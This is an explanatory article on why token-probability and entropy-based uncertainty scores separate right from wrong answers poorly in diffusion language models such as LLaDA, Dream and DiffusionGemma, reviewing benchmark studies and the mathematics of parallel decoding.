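# Why token-probability and attention-based uncertainty scores can fail for language models that do not generate left to right

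## How the two kinds of model generate text, and what an uncertainty score is for

An uncertainty score is a number attached to a language model's answer that should be high when the answer is wrong and low when it is right. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true, so the wording rarely reveals a false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Many scores therefore use numbers that the model computed while generating the answer: the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), the entropy of each prediction (how widely the probability spreads over the alternatives), or the attention weights, which set how strongly each position draws on the others.

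Researchers designed most of these scores for left-to-right models, also called autoregressive models, which produce each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. Nearly all well-known chatbots work this way. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of noise and turns it into text over several passes, changing many positions at once. It also outputs probabilities over tokens, so a program written for a left-to-right model will often run on it and return a score. But that score may not mean what its designers assumed, because the two kinds of model compute different things.

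### Left-to-right generation and three scores built on it

Write x for the prompt and y₁ to y_L for the L tokens of the answer. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole answer into one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The rule holds for any distribution over sequences, but a left-to-right model is special because it outputs exactly these factors as it generates. It is trained to predict each token from the true tokens before it, and in use it predicts each token from those it has already generated. No position can attend to later ones, so later tokens cannot change an earlier prediction.

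*Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a weakness because the model cannot correct an early mistake. But it also makes scoring simpler, because each token has one probability, computed once and in one context. The product of those probabilities is the sequence likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

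Three simple scores follow from this, and Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, use all three as baselines in a systematic comparison on diffusion models. A small invented example shows how they work. Asked which US city has the most inhabitants, a model answers "New York City" in three tokens. It gives "New" a probability of 0.8 and "Los" the other 0.2. After "New" it gives "York" 0.9 and "Orleans" 0.1. After "New York" it gives "City" 0.5 and the end-of-answer marker 0.5. (A real model spreads some probability over its entire vocabulary, which in some models runs to more than 200,000 tokens.)

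Maximum sequence probability is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Subtracting this from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.64, and taking its negative natural logarithm instead gives 1.02. Both scores rank answers in the same order.

The product shrinks with every added token, so long answers look bad. Thirty tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.04, far below the 0.36 of the short answer, though no single token was in much doubt. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the negative log-probabilities before exponentiating:

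$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\right)$$

For "New York City", this gives exp(1.02 / 3) = 1.41, the same uncertainty per token as an even choice among 1.41 options. The thirty-token answer scores 1.11, so it now counts as the safer answer.

Mean token entropy uses the whole probability distribution at each position, not only the chosen token's probability. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. The three positions have entropies of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.69, and their mean is 0.51.

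The largest of those entropies is for "City", even though "New York" would have been just as correct. So even on the models they were made for, these scores mix doubt about wording with doubt about truth. More elaborate methods weight the tokens by attention or compare several sampled answers, but the three basic scores take the least compute because they need only the run that produced the answer.

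### Masked diffusion, step by step

Masked diffusion is the more common of the two main kinds of diffusion language model. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the version used in their model, LLaDA. In training, a program replaces random tokens of a text with a mask symbol, and the network learns to restore them. To generate an answer, the network starts with every answer token masked and fills them in.

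The user first chooses an answer length L and a number of steps N. The sampler, the program that turns the network's predictions into text, fills all L positions with mask symbols and then repeats one denoising step:

1. The network takes the prompt and the current sequence and outputs a probability distribution for every masked position at once. Its attention runs in both directions, so a prediction for the third position can draw on the second and on the tenth.
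2. The sampler takes the most probable token at each masked position and records its probability as the confidence of that position.
3. The sampler keeps the most confident predictions and turns the others back into masks. Keeping a prediction is its commitment; turning it back is remasking. After step k, about kL/N positions hold committed tokens.

Suppose a masked model produces "New York City" in three steps, again with invented numbers. With all three positions masked, the network predicts "New" with probability 0.6, "York" with 0.5 and "City" with 0.7. The sampler commits "City" and remasks the other two. With "City" in place, "New" rises to 0.7 and "York" to 0.8, and the sampler commits "York". In the last step, "New" rises to 0.99. The text is the same as before, but "New" now has three different probabilities, and the network never computed the probability of "York" given only the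 prompt and "New", which is a factor in the left-to-right chain rule. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that a diffusion model does not supply such factors directly. They still apply the three basic scores, using the probabilities from the final denoising step.

In theory, the choice of which tokens to remask should be random, because training masks tokens at random. Nie and colleagues found that remasking the least confident predictions works better, and *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training these models, also reports poor results with random remasking. A committed token normally stays fixed for the rest of the run, as *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) explains. LLaDA's sampler ensures this by assigning every committed position a confidence of 1 in later steps. Anyone who reads confidences from the sampler must distinguish these assigned values from the network's own predictions. Other samplers allow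 committed tokens to be remasked. *MDPO* proposes remasking based on the highest confidence each position has reached so far, so a token committed early with low confidence can be masked again.

The sampler saves time by committing several tokens per step. If N is a quarter of L, it commits four at a time. Many current samplers also use the confidences to set how many tokens to accept in each step, so an easy answer takes fewer steps than a hard one.

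Most systems also divide the answer into blocks. They complete one block by the loop above, freeze it and move on to the next, so the order is left to right between blocks and free within them. In their experiments with three masked models, Vazhentsev and colleagues use blocks of 5 tokens for short factual questions and 32 for school mathematics, summaries and translations. *Mask-Guided KV Cache Eviction in Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why current systems use blocks. Over a long stretch of text, parallel prediction weakens the dependencies among tokens predicted together. Also, once a block is final, the model can store its intermediate results and reuse them, whereas a fully bidirectional model has to recompute them at every step.

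The length of the output has to be set beforehand, whereas a left-to-right model can stop at any point. Nie and colleagues handle short answers by padding them with end-of-text tokens during fine-tuning. The model learns to predict these filler tokens like any others, so they have probabilities too, even though the program strips them from the finished output.

The training loss for an answer y to a prompt x is

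$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,y,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_{t,i} = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_t, x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and M for the mask symbol. For each training example, the program draws a masking ratio t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and masks each answer token with probability t, which gives the partly masked answer y_t. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 at a masked position and 0 elsewhere. The factor 1/t compensates for the small number of terms in the sum when an answer is lightly masked. If t is 0.5, only "York" is masked, and the network gives "York" a probability of 0.9, the example contributes −ln 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.21.

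Two properties of this loss matter for uncertainty scores. First, averaged over the data, it is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so training minimizes the bound and never computes the negative log-likelihood itself. Second, positions whose tokens are already visible contribute nothing to the loss, so although the network still outputs a distribution at those positions, the training objective does not specify what it should be.

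### Uniform diffusion and some older relatives

Uniform diffusion uses random tokens as noise instead of a mask symbol. Generation starts from tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and training corrupts a text by swapping some of its tokens for random ones. Nothing in the sequence marks which positions are noise, so the network predicts the clean token at every position, including those where the current token is already correct.

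DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, is the main large-scale example. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it works on a "canvas" of 256 tokens, and its loss sums over all 256 positions. In each step, the sampler orders the positions by entropy, lowest first, and accepts predictions until the running total of entropy exceeds 0.1. It fills all other positions with new random tokens. An accepted token can still change in the next step, and tokens become final only when the canvas is finished. Sampling stops when the mean entropy is at most 0.005 and the top predictions match those of the previous step, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

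Filling in masked words is older than either method. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, learned to restore masked words using the context on both sides, with a fixed masking ratio of about 15 per cent. Nie and colleagues stress that varying the ratio from 0 to 1 makes the training objective a bound on the likelihood of whole texts, and so makes the method a proper way to generate them.

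Any-order autoregressive models apply the chain rule in a random order of positions instead of from left to right, and learn to predict each token from those earlier in that order. Their loss, averaged over all orders, equals the masked diffusion loss. A masked diffusion model therefore behaves like an any-order model when it commits one token per step in random order. It behaves differently when it commits several tokens at once or picks the order by confidence. Insertion models add tokens between existing ones, so a token's position is not final until generation ends. Each probability in an insertion model covers both a token and the place where it is inserted.

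### The models behind the measurements

Most of the evidence on uncertainty in diffusion language models comes from a few open models. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and found that it performed about as well as LLaMA3 8B, a left-to-right model of the same size. LLaDA-1.5 is a later version improved by preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

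*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and was then trained with masked diffusion on 580 billion tokens. Like Qwen2.5, Dream uses the network's internal state at position i to predict the token at position i + 1, whereas other masked models predict the token at position i itself. A scoring program that reads Dream's raw outputs as if they were LLaDA's would therefore be off by one position.

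ReFusion (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is an 8-billion-parameter hybrid of diffusion and left-to-right generation. It divides the answer into short slots of fixed length. A diffusion step picks slots that depend little on one another, and the model then fills them in parallel, each from left to right. ReFusion uses the causal attention of a left-to-right model, so some of its token probabilities are closer to chain-rule factors than LLaDA's are.

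DiffusionGemma is the largest of the group, with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Google DeepMind made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a left-to-right model. The second stage of fine-tuning rewards good answers and also lowers the model's predictive entropy, because lower entropy lets the sampler stop sooner. An entropy-based score for a finished answer therefore partly reflects training for speed. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also notes that when its developers ran the model with few steps before that second stage, it often fell into loops of repeated tokens. The text was worthless, but the model's entropy collapsed to a very low level, which triggered the sampler to stop.

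Vazhentsev and colleagues test LLaDA-1.5, Dream, ReFusion and DiffusionGemma. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of hallucination detection, uses LLaDA and Dream.

Newer models have appeared since the 2025 models in this list. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares DiffusionGemma with Mercury 2, a commercial model from Inception Labs, with the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 Flash, and with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It also mentions Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion. Mercury and Gemini Diffusion are available only through their makers' interfaces, which limits what outsiders can measure inside them. Developers have already built on DiffusionGemma for drafting radiology reports and for speech recognition, as in *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). DiffusionGemma's attraction is its speed,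 about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, though its developers say it is somewhat less capable than the Gemma 4 model it came from.

### Ranking and calibration

A system uses an uncertainty score to decide what to do with an answer. If the score is above a set threshold, the system can abstain, pass the answer to a person or a second model for checking, or try again. Checking is the obvious choice when the system is drafting a radiology report. The score needs to rank answers well, so wrong answers should score higher than right ones, but its scale doesn't matter.

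AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks answers that are either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. Chang and colleagues use AUROC to evaluate their detectors.

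Translations and summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so Vazhentsev and colleagues prefer to evaluate uncertainty scores on them with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They discard the most uncertain answers step by step and plot the average quality of those that remain. The PRR is the area that the score gains over random discarding, divided by the area that a perfect ordering would gain. It is 0 for random discarding, 1 for a perfect ordering, and negative when good answers are discarded first. They compute it only until half the answers have been discarded, because they consider a system that rejects more than that to be of little practical use.

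Calibration is a different property. When a calibrated model's stated confidence is 80 per cent, it is right 80 per cent of the time. To measure calibration, answers are grouped by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean confidence and the share of right answers in each group, weighted by group size. Calibration matters when a person reads the confidence as a probability, for instance to weigh it against the consequences of a mistake.

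A score can do well on one property and badly on the other. Take four answers, two right and two wrong, and three methods that each assign a confidence to them:

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | PRR | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Method A ranks the answers perfectly, but its average confidence is 0.975 when only half of them are right. Method C is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answer to check. Method B puts one of four pairs in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.75. Its PRR is lower still, at 0.4, because after discarding half the answers by B's scores, one of the two that remain is still wrong.

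ECE also depends on the scale of the score, while ranking does not. Entropy and perplexity are not probabilities, so Vazhentsev and colleagues first rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset. Rescaling method A's confidences in the same way gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Its ECE falls from 0.475 to about 0.17, while its AUROC and PRR stay at 1. AUROC and PRR are therefore the figures to look at first when choosing which answers to withhold, check or retry.

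## How well token-probability scores separate right answers from wrong ones

By these measures, token-probability scores do poorly on diffusion language models. When a model has to write out an answer, the scores usually rank right answers above wrong ones little better than chance. They do much better on multiple-choice questions, except on one model. The same scores are also imperfect on left-to-right models, so diffusion explains only part of the weakness. How large a part is unclear, because none of the available studies compared the scores on both kinds of model.

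### The largest study

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their four models on eight datasets. Four contain questions: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), TriviaQA (general knowledge), CoQA (conversations about a text) and GSM8k (school mathematics). Two are for summarization, SamSum of chat dialogues and XSum of news articles. The last two are for translation into English, WMT14 from French and WMT19 from German. Each test set has 2,000 examples, except GSM8k with 1,319 and SamSum with 819.

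The models decoded greedily, which means that the sampler always took the most probable token. A program then graded each answer. On MMLU and GSM8k it only had to compare the result with the answer key. For translations it used COMET, a trained model that rates translation quality, and for the other four datasets AlignScore, a trained model that rates factual consistency. The researchers took the three basic scores from the token probabilities at the final denoising step and computed the PRR up to 50 per cent rejection. These are the means over the eight datasets:

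| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Dream | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| ReFusion | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A PRR of 0.11 means the score achieves about a tenth of the improvement that a perfect ordering would. A method that compares several sampled answers to the same question reached mean PRRs of 0.30 to 0.47 on these models, but it required much more computation.

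The individual results behind the averages vary widely. On XSum, sequence probability stays between −0.07 and 0.04 on all four models, and on CoQA entropy never exceeds 0.06. The worst result is −0.27, for perplexity on ReFusion's GSM8k answers. Discarding the answers with the highest perplexity there would leave a worse set than discarding at random. Yet entropy, computed from the same distributions for the same answers, reaches 0.32.

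Entropy works fairly well on translation, with PRRs from 0.30 to 0.44 on LLaDA-1.5, Dream and ReFusion. This is likely because clumsy wording makes a translation worse, so uncertainty about wording is partly uncertainty about quality. A side experiment is consistent with this. It used GPT-2, an old left-to-right model, to compute the perplexity of LLaDA-1.5's finished answers, which measures how fluent they are. Perplexity had a mean PRR of only 0.05, and it correlated moderately with answer quality on the two translation sets and weakly on most of the others.

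DiffusionGemma is the only model on which entropy does not have the best mean. The training that lowered its entropy may have made the score less useful. DiffusionGemma has the best result for sequence probability and is the largest of the four models, which range from 7 to 26 billion parameters. But it is also the only uniform diffusion model, so its lead is weak evidence of how sequence probability would perform on bigger models.

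The paper gives no error bars. The researchers argue that greedy decoding and fixed random seeds make the results reproducible, which is true for these questions. But a different set of 2,000 questions would give somewhat different figures, so gaps of a few hundredths in the table mean little.

### The one-token test

Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the weak results to a mismatch between how diffusion models generate text and the probabilities that the scores use. *TRE* (2026), which proposes another detector for diffusion models, says more cautiously that methods built for left-to-right models may not apply directly or may perform below their best.

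MMLU allows a rough test of the mismatch explanation. The model answers with a letter, which according to the researchers is a single token generated in a single step. There are no other token probabilities to multiply or average, and the order in which tokens are committed can't affect the result. The score is just the probability of one token given the prompt, which a left-to-right model would also compute. If the mismatch spoils the scores on longer answers, they should separate right answers from wrong ones better on MMLU.

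| Model | Sequence probability, MMLU | Perplexity, MMLU | Entropy, MMLU | Sequence probability, mean of the other seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Dream | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| ReFusion | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The scores recover strongly on three of the four models. Dream's overall mean for sequence probability is 0.13, but it falls to 0.05 without MMLU.

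Sequence probability can be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones even when the answers are short. LLaDA-1.5 and Dream complete their TriviaQA answers within one block of five tokens, yet sequence probability's score for separating them falls to 0.05 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.15 on Dream. The score is higher on DiffusionGemma, at 0.40.

The recovery on MMLU fits the idea that token-probability scores become less reliable when an answer has several tokens. But a multiple-choice letter, unlike a TriviaQA answer, also has no synonyms, which removes uncertainty about wording. The scores should therefore work better on MMLU for left-to-right models too, so judging by the recovery alone overstates how much harm diffusion does.

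All three scores rank ReFusion's MMLU answers about as well as chance. The probability at the moment of commitment gives a PRR of 0.51 on the same questions, so the model's probabilities did contain useful information, but it was lost by the final step.

Some models may also not have given one-token answers. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability, so perplexity and sequence probability must rank the answers in the same order and get the same PRR. Their PRRs match on LLaDA-1.5 and DiffusionGemma but differ on Dream (0.71 against 0.56) and ReFusion. The generation limit for MMLU was three tokens, so the scores for Dream and ReFusion may have included something besides the answer letter, such as a filler token.

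The exception does not refute the mismatch explanation, but it shows that token probabilities are not always reliable for short answers. Similarity to left-to-right models does not ensure reliability either, since ReFusion is the closest of the four to an ordinary language model and has the worst result.

### Two smaller studies

Chang and colleagues tested the original LLaDA and Dream on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from several texts) and CommonsenseQA (which is multiple-choice). They drew 400 questions from each dataset and used 200 of them for the final test, which they ran once with 128 generation steps and once with 64. They mainly wanted to introduce a detector trained on the denoising trajectory, and they included perplexity and entropy among the baselines.

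Their perplexity is a different quantity from the one in the larger study. It is calculated by repeatedly masking random parts of the finished answer and averaging how well the model recovers them, rather than by reading perplexity at the final step. On LLaDA this gave a mean AUROC of 54.9 per cent. It was at chance on TriviaQA (50.4 and 47.6 per cent for the two settings) and HotpotQA (49.3 and 51.2 per cent), and worked moderately well only on CommonsenseQA, at about 65 per cent. An entropy score averaged over the length of the answer did slightly better, with a mean of 57.8 per cent, and was also much higher on CommonsenseQA than on the other two datasets.

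That jump supports the suspicion about MMLU. CommonsenseQA outputs had room for far more than one token, yet perplexity still did some 15 points better there than on the open questions, so the multiple-choice format seems to help by itself.

With only 200 questions, if half of the answers are wrong, a score that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones will fall between about 42 and 58 per cent in 19 out of 20 tests. The TriviaQA and HotpotQA figures are therefore indistinguishable from chance and from each other, but the CommonsenseQA figures are clearly above chance.

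A second worry is the grading. For the two sets of open questions, another language model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether an answer was right, and it agreed with human graders on 90 per cent of the TriviaQA answers and 84 per cent of those from HotpotQA. Wrong labels pull any AUROC towards 50 per cent. The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple case, in which right and wrong answers are equally common and the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the score. With a share e of wrong labels, the relation is

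$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1 - 2e)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Even with the judge's mistakes, a score with a true AUROC of 75 per cent would measure 70 per cent on TriviaQA and 67 per cent on HotpotQA. The mistakes could therefore hide a weak signal, but they couldn't reduce a good score to chance level. The larger study supports this, since sequence probability has a PRR of at most 0.16 on any model even on GSM8k, where a program only compares the result with the answer key.

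Hemmat, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *TDGNet*, also compared a detector of their own with token-based scores on LLaDA and Dream. They used 300 test questions per dataset, with outputs of 32 tokens generated in 16 steps. They labelled the answers by matching them against the reference answer, so a correct answer in unexpected words may count as wrong. Their AUROC figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

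| Model and score | Math | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, perplexity | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LLaDA, averaged entropy | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Dream, perplexity | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Dream, averaged entropy | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With 300 questions, chance alone can produce values between about 0.43 and 0.57, again assuming half the answers are wrong. Every value in the HotpotQA and TriviaQA columns falls within that range.

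The mathematics result on LLaDA is the exception. Perplexity reaches 0.67, whereas in the larger study its PRR on LLaDA-1.5's GSM8k answers is only 0.04. Answer length may explain some of this difference. Vazhentsev and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for a mathematics answer, enough to write out the working, and most tokens in a worked solution are not part of the final result. With 32 tokens, the final number has much more weight in the average.

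Hemmat and colleagues also tried to find the false tokens within an answer. The entropy at each position reached an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while token probability reached 0.68 and 0.60. These figures are well above those for whole answers, so averaging a score over all positions seems to lose some useful information. Some of the difference may have a trivial cause. Words such as "the" and "of" are easy to predict and rarely make a statement false, so entropy could do fairly well just by being lower for function words than for names and dates.

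### Why the results for Dream disagree

In the larger study, perplexity and entropy both have their best mean PRR on Dream. Hemmat and colleagues instead find that both scores do worse on Dream than on LLaDA. Chang and colleagues report no figures for Dream because their estimates of perplexity and entropy often diverged to infinity.

Chang and colleagues blame restricted access to Dream's intermediate outputs, although elsewhere they list Dream among the models that provide them. Another possible cause is that Dream's outputs are shifted by one position. A program written for LLaDA would then look up each token in its neighbour's distribution and often find a probability close to zero, whose negative logarithm is very large. This is a guess, but anyone with the code could check it quickly.

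In Hemmat and colleagues' experiments, Dream often produced strings of repeated punctuation when the prompt had no worked examples, whatever number of steps or prompt template they tried. To get usable text, they assembled a test collection of about 2,000 answers, half right and half wrong. They collected the right answers at a low sampling temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token, and the wrong ones at a high temperature, where it picks less probable tokens more often.

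Temperature is therefore mixed up with correctness in that collection. Perplexity still reached only 0.54, even though the wrong answers should contain more improbable tokens. The researchers also filtered out incoherent text, which may have removed the answers that perplexity would have caught most easily. Because the collection was curated, the figure can't be applied to Dream in ordinary use. In the larger study, Dream decoded greedily, and the prompts for MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8k contained five worked examples, which may have kept the model from collapsing.

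Most of the disagreement disappears on TriviaQA, the only dataset that all three studies used. For Dream, perplexity has a PRR of 0.12 on TriviaQA in the larger study and an AUROC of 0.54 in the curated collection, both weak. Dream's high averages in the larger study come from MMLU and, for entropy, from translation. Hemmat and colleagues did not test MMLU or translation.

### How much of the weakness is specific to diffusion

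Token-probability scores can be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones even in left-to-right models. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports results for a small Qwen2.5 model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Mean token entropy over the whole response scored about 58 per cent, apparently on the AUROC scale. Averaging over only the final answer's tokens raised this to about 70 per cent.

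The left-to-right model's 58 per cent is no better than averaged entropy's score on LLaDA. That model has at most 3 billion parameters and was tested on different tasks, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it is a reason not to blame diffusion for every low score, since a long response dilutes the signal from the tokens that matter, whatever order the model generates them in.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on five left-to-right models. Two methods that compare several answers to the same question performed best overall, consistently beating the other approaches, including scores from a single pass. Vazhentsev and colleagues find a similar advantage for methods that use repeated answers on diffusion models, so this ranking is not specific to diffusion models.

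A proper comparison would use Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, the left-to-right model that Dream's developers started from. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared error rates for this pair, and for LLaDA and LLaMA-3 8B, but did not test uncertainty scores. On short factual questions, 92.5 per cent of the answers that Dream attempted were false, against 89.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for LLaDA and LLaMA-3 8B were 95.1 and 85.9 per cent.

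The kinds of error a model makes affect the AUROC more than its error rate, which does not by itself lower the AUROC when it rises. Guo and Tan examined 200 false outputs from the two diffusion models and found many that ended in leftover fragments or switched to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial. They attribute these failures to the diffusion process. So even with the ideal pair of models, the scores would have to detect partly different mistakes.

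Another team could run a paired test of the scores by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same questions, because Vazhentsev and colleagues took their datasets and prompts from LM-Polygraph, an open framework for testing uncertainty scores. Borrowing figures from older work would not be enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), for example, applies the same three scores and also reports PRR, on LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. But it uses base models, whereas all four diffusion models were trained to follow instructions, so a gap between the two sets of results could have several causes.

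Results from diffusion models alone give a rough estimate of how much of the failure is specific to diffusion. In a left-to-right model, a token has the same probability when the model commits to it and when the answer is complete, so any difference between those two probabilities is specific to diffusion. In the larger study, averaging the log-probabilities at commitment gives a mean PRR of 0.30 to 0.38, depending on the model, while perplexity at the final step gets half of that or less on every model. By this estimate, at least half of the ranking ability that token probabilities could offer is lost for reasons that left-to-right models do not share. Much of the remaining gap between 0.38 and a perfect 1 may well come from the ordinary weakness of token probabilities as a guide to truth.

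## Why token probabilities do not multiply into the probability of the answer

The product of an answer's token probabilities equals the probability of the answer only if each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens already included in the product. A left-to-right model meets this condition automatically. A diffusion model violates it whenever the sampler fills several positions in one step, because the network computes the probabilities for each position before the sampler has chosen tokens for the others.

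### Two positions filled in one step

*How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two masked positions that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. The network outputs a separate distribution for each position, giving "New" and "Los" 0.5 each at the first and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. Both distributions are correct. But a sampler that fills both positions at once draws the two tokens independently, so every combination, including "New Angeles" and "Los York", has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

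| Text | Correct probability | Both positions in one step | One position at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the sampler fills in "New" first, the network receives it as input before predicting the second token. It then gives "York" a probability of 1, so the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

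The 0.25 is correct, since a sampler that fills both positions together writes "New York" a quarter of the time. But it writes "New Angeles" just as often. The number is useless here as an uncertainty score because it is the same for a real city and a nonexistent one.

Always taking the most probable token doesn't help. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.4 for "Los Angeles", 0.3 for "New York" and 0.3 for "New Orleans". The most probable first token is "New", at 0.6, and the most probable second token is "Angeles", at 0.4. Greedy decoding in one step writes "New Angeles", whose product of 0.24 is higher than that of any of the three real cities. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a similar example, in which the prompt allows only "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" and parallel decoding makes "Harry Wars" the most likely output.

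### How much the product misses

The information that the product leaves out has an exact measure, the conditional total correlation. For a set S of positions that the sampler fills in one step, it is

$$C(S \mid c) = \sum_{i \in S} H(Y_i \mid c) - H(Y_S \mid c)$$

Here c is the prompt and the tokens already visible, H(Y_i | c) is the entropy of one position taken alone, and H(Y_S | c) is the entropy of the whole combination. In the first city example, each position has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the combination, since it is an even choice between two cities. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Total correlation is zero only if the positions are independent.

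Better training cannot remove this loss. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the error of a parallel step into two parts. If P is the true distribution and q_i the network's prediction for position i, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(Y_S \mid c)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i \in S} q_i\Big) = C(S \mid c) + \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y_i \mid c)\,\|\,q_i\big)$$

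KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Perfect predictions for individual positions reduce the sum on the right to zero but do not change C. *ParallelBench* (2025), a set of tests for parallel decoding, therefore treats total correlation as a limit that no model design can overcome.

Total correlation is also the average number of bits by which the product understates a text's log-probability. For "New York" the shortfall is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. The shortfall can change how answers rank because it differs between them. It depends on how many tokens the sampler fills in together and how strongly those tokens are linked. If two answers are equally probable, but the sampler fills in a two-token name as a pair in one and one token at a time in the other, the first will look less certain.

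The correction can't be calculated from the same probabilities either. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins that always show exactly two heads. Each coin has a 0.5 probability of heads in both cases, but the total correlation is 0 in the first case and 1.42 bits in the second. Any formula that uses only the probabilities at single positions must give the same result for both.

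Trained models do not produce arbitrary dependencies, however, so their probabilities give some indication of the loss. Asadov and colleagues estimated total correlation for blocks of four adjacent tokens on the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and of Dream-Coder, a variant of Dream for programming. They revealed each block one token at a time in 64 random orders, added up the entropies at each step, and subtracted the average total across orders from the sum of the single-position entropies. On three of the four models, a predictor that used only single-position probabilities was off by about one bit. The exception was the instruction-tuned Dream-Coder, mainly on ordinary prose.

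The losses can be large. On LLaDA's base version, the mean estimate was 1.78 bits when the text on both sides of the block was visible and 5.47 bits when everything from the block onwards was masked. A shortfall of 5.47 bits makes a text look about 44 times less probable than it is. A real sampler would rarely fill such a block in one step, because it tends to choose positions where the network's confidence is high, and these leave less room for dependency. Even so, four two-way choices with a confidence of 0.9 each can have a total correlation of up to 1.4 bits.

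### One text, several probabilities

Filling one token per step reduces total correlation to zero, but the answer may still not have a single probability. The chain rule holds for any order of the tokens, so if all of a network's predictions came from one distribution, their product would be the same in every order. A left-to-right model uses only one order, so it gives only one product. A masked model learns to predict tokens under every pattern of masks, but its training does not force those predictions to be consistent with one distribution.

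Suppose a network gives "New" a probability of 0.6 when both positions are masked, and "York" 0.9 once "New" is visible. The product is 0.54. If "York" is filled in first, the network gives it 0.5 and then gives "New" 0.99, so the product is 0.495. Both calculations apply the chain rule correctly but give different probabilities for the same two words.

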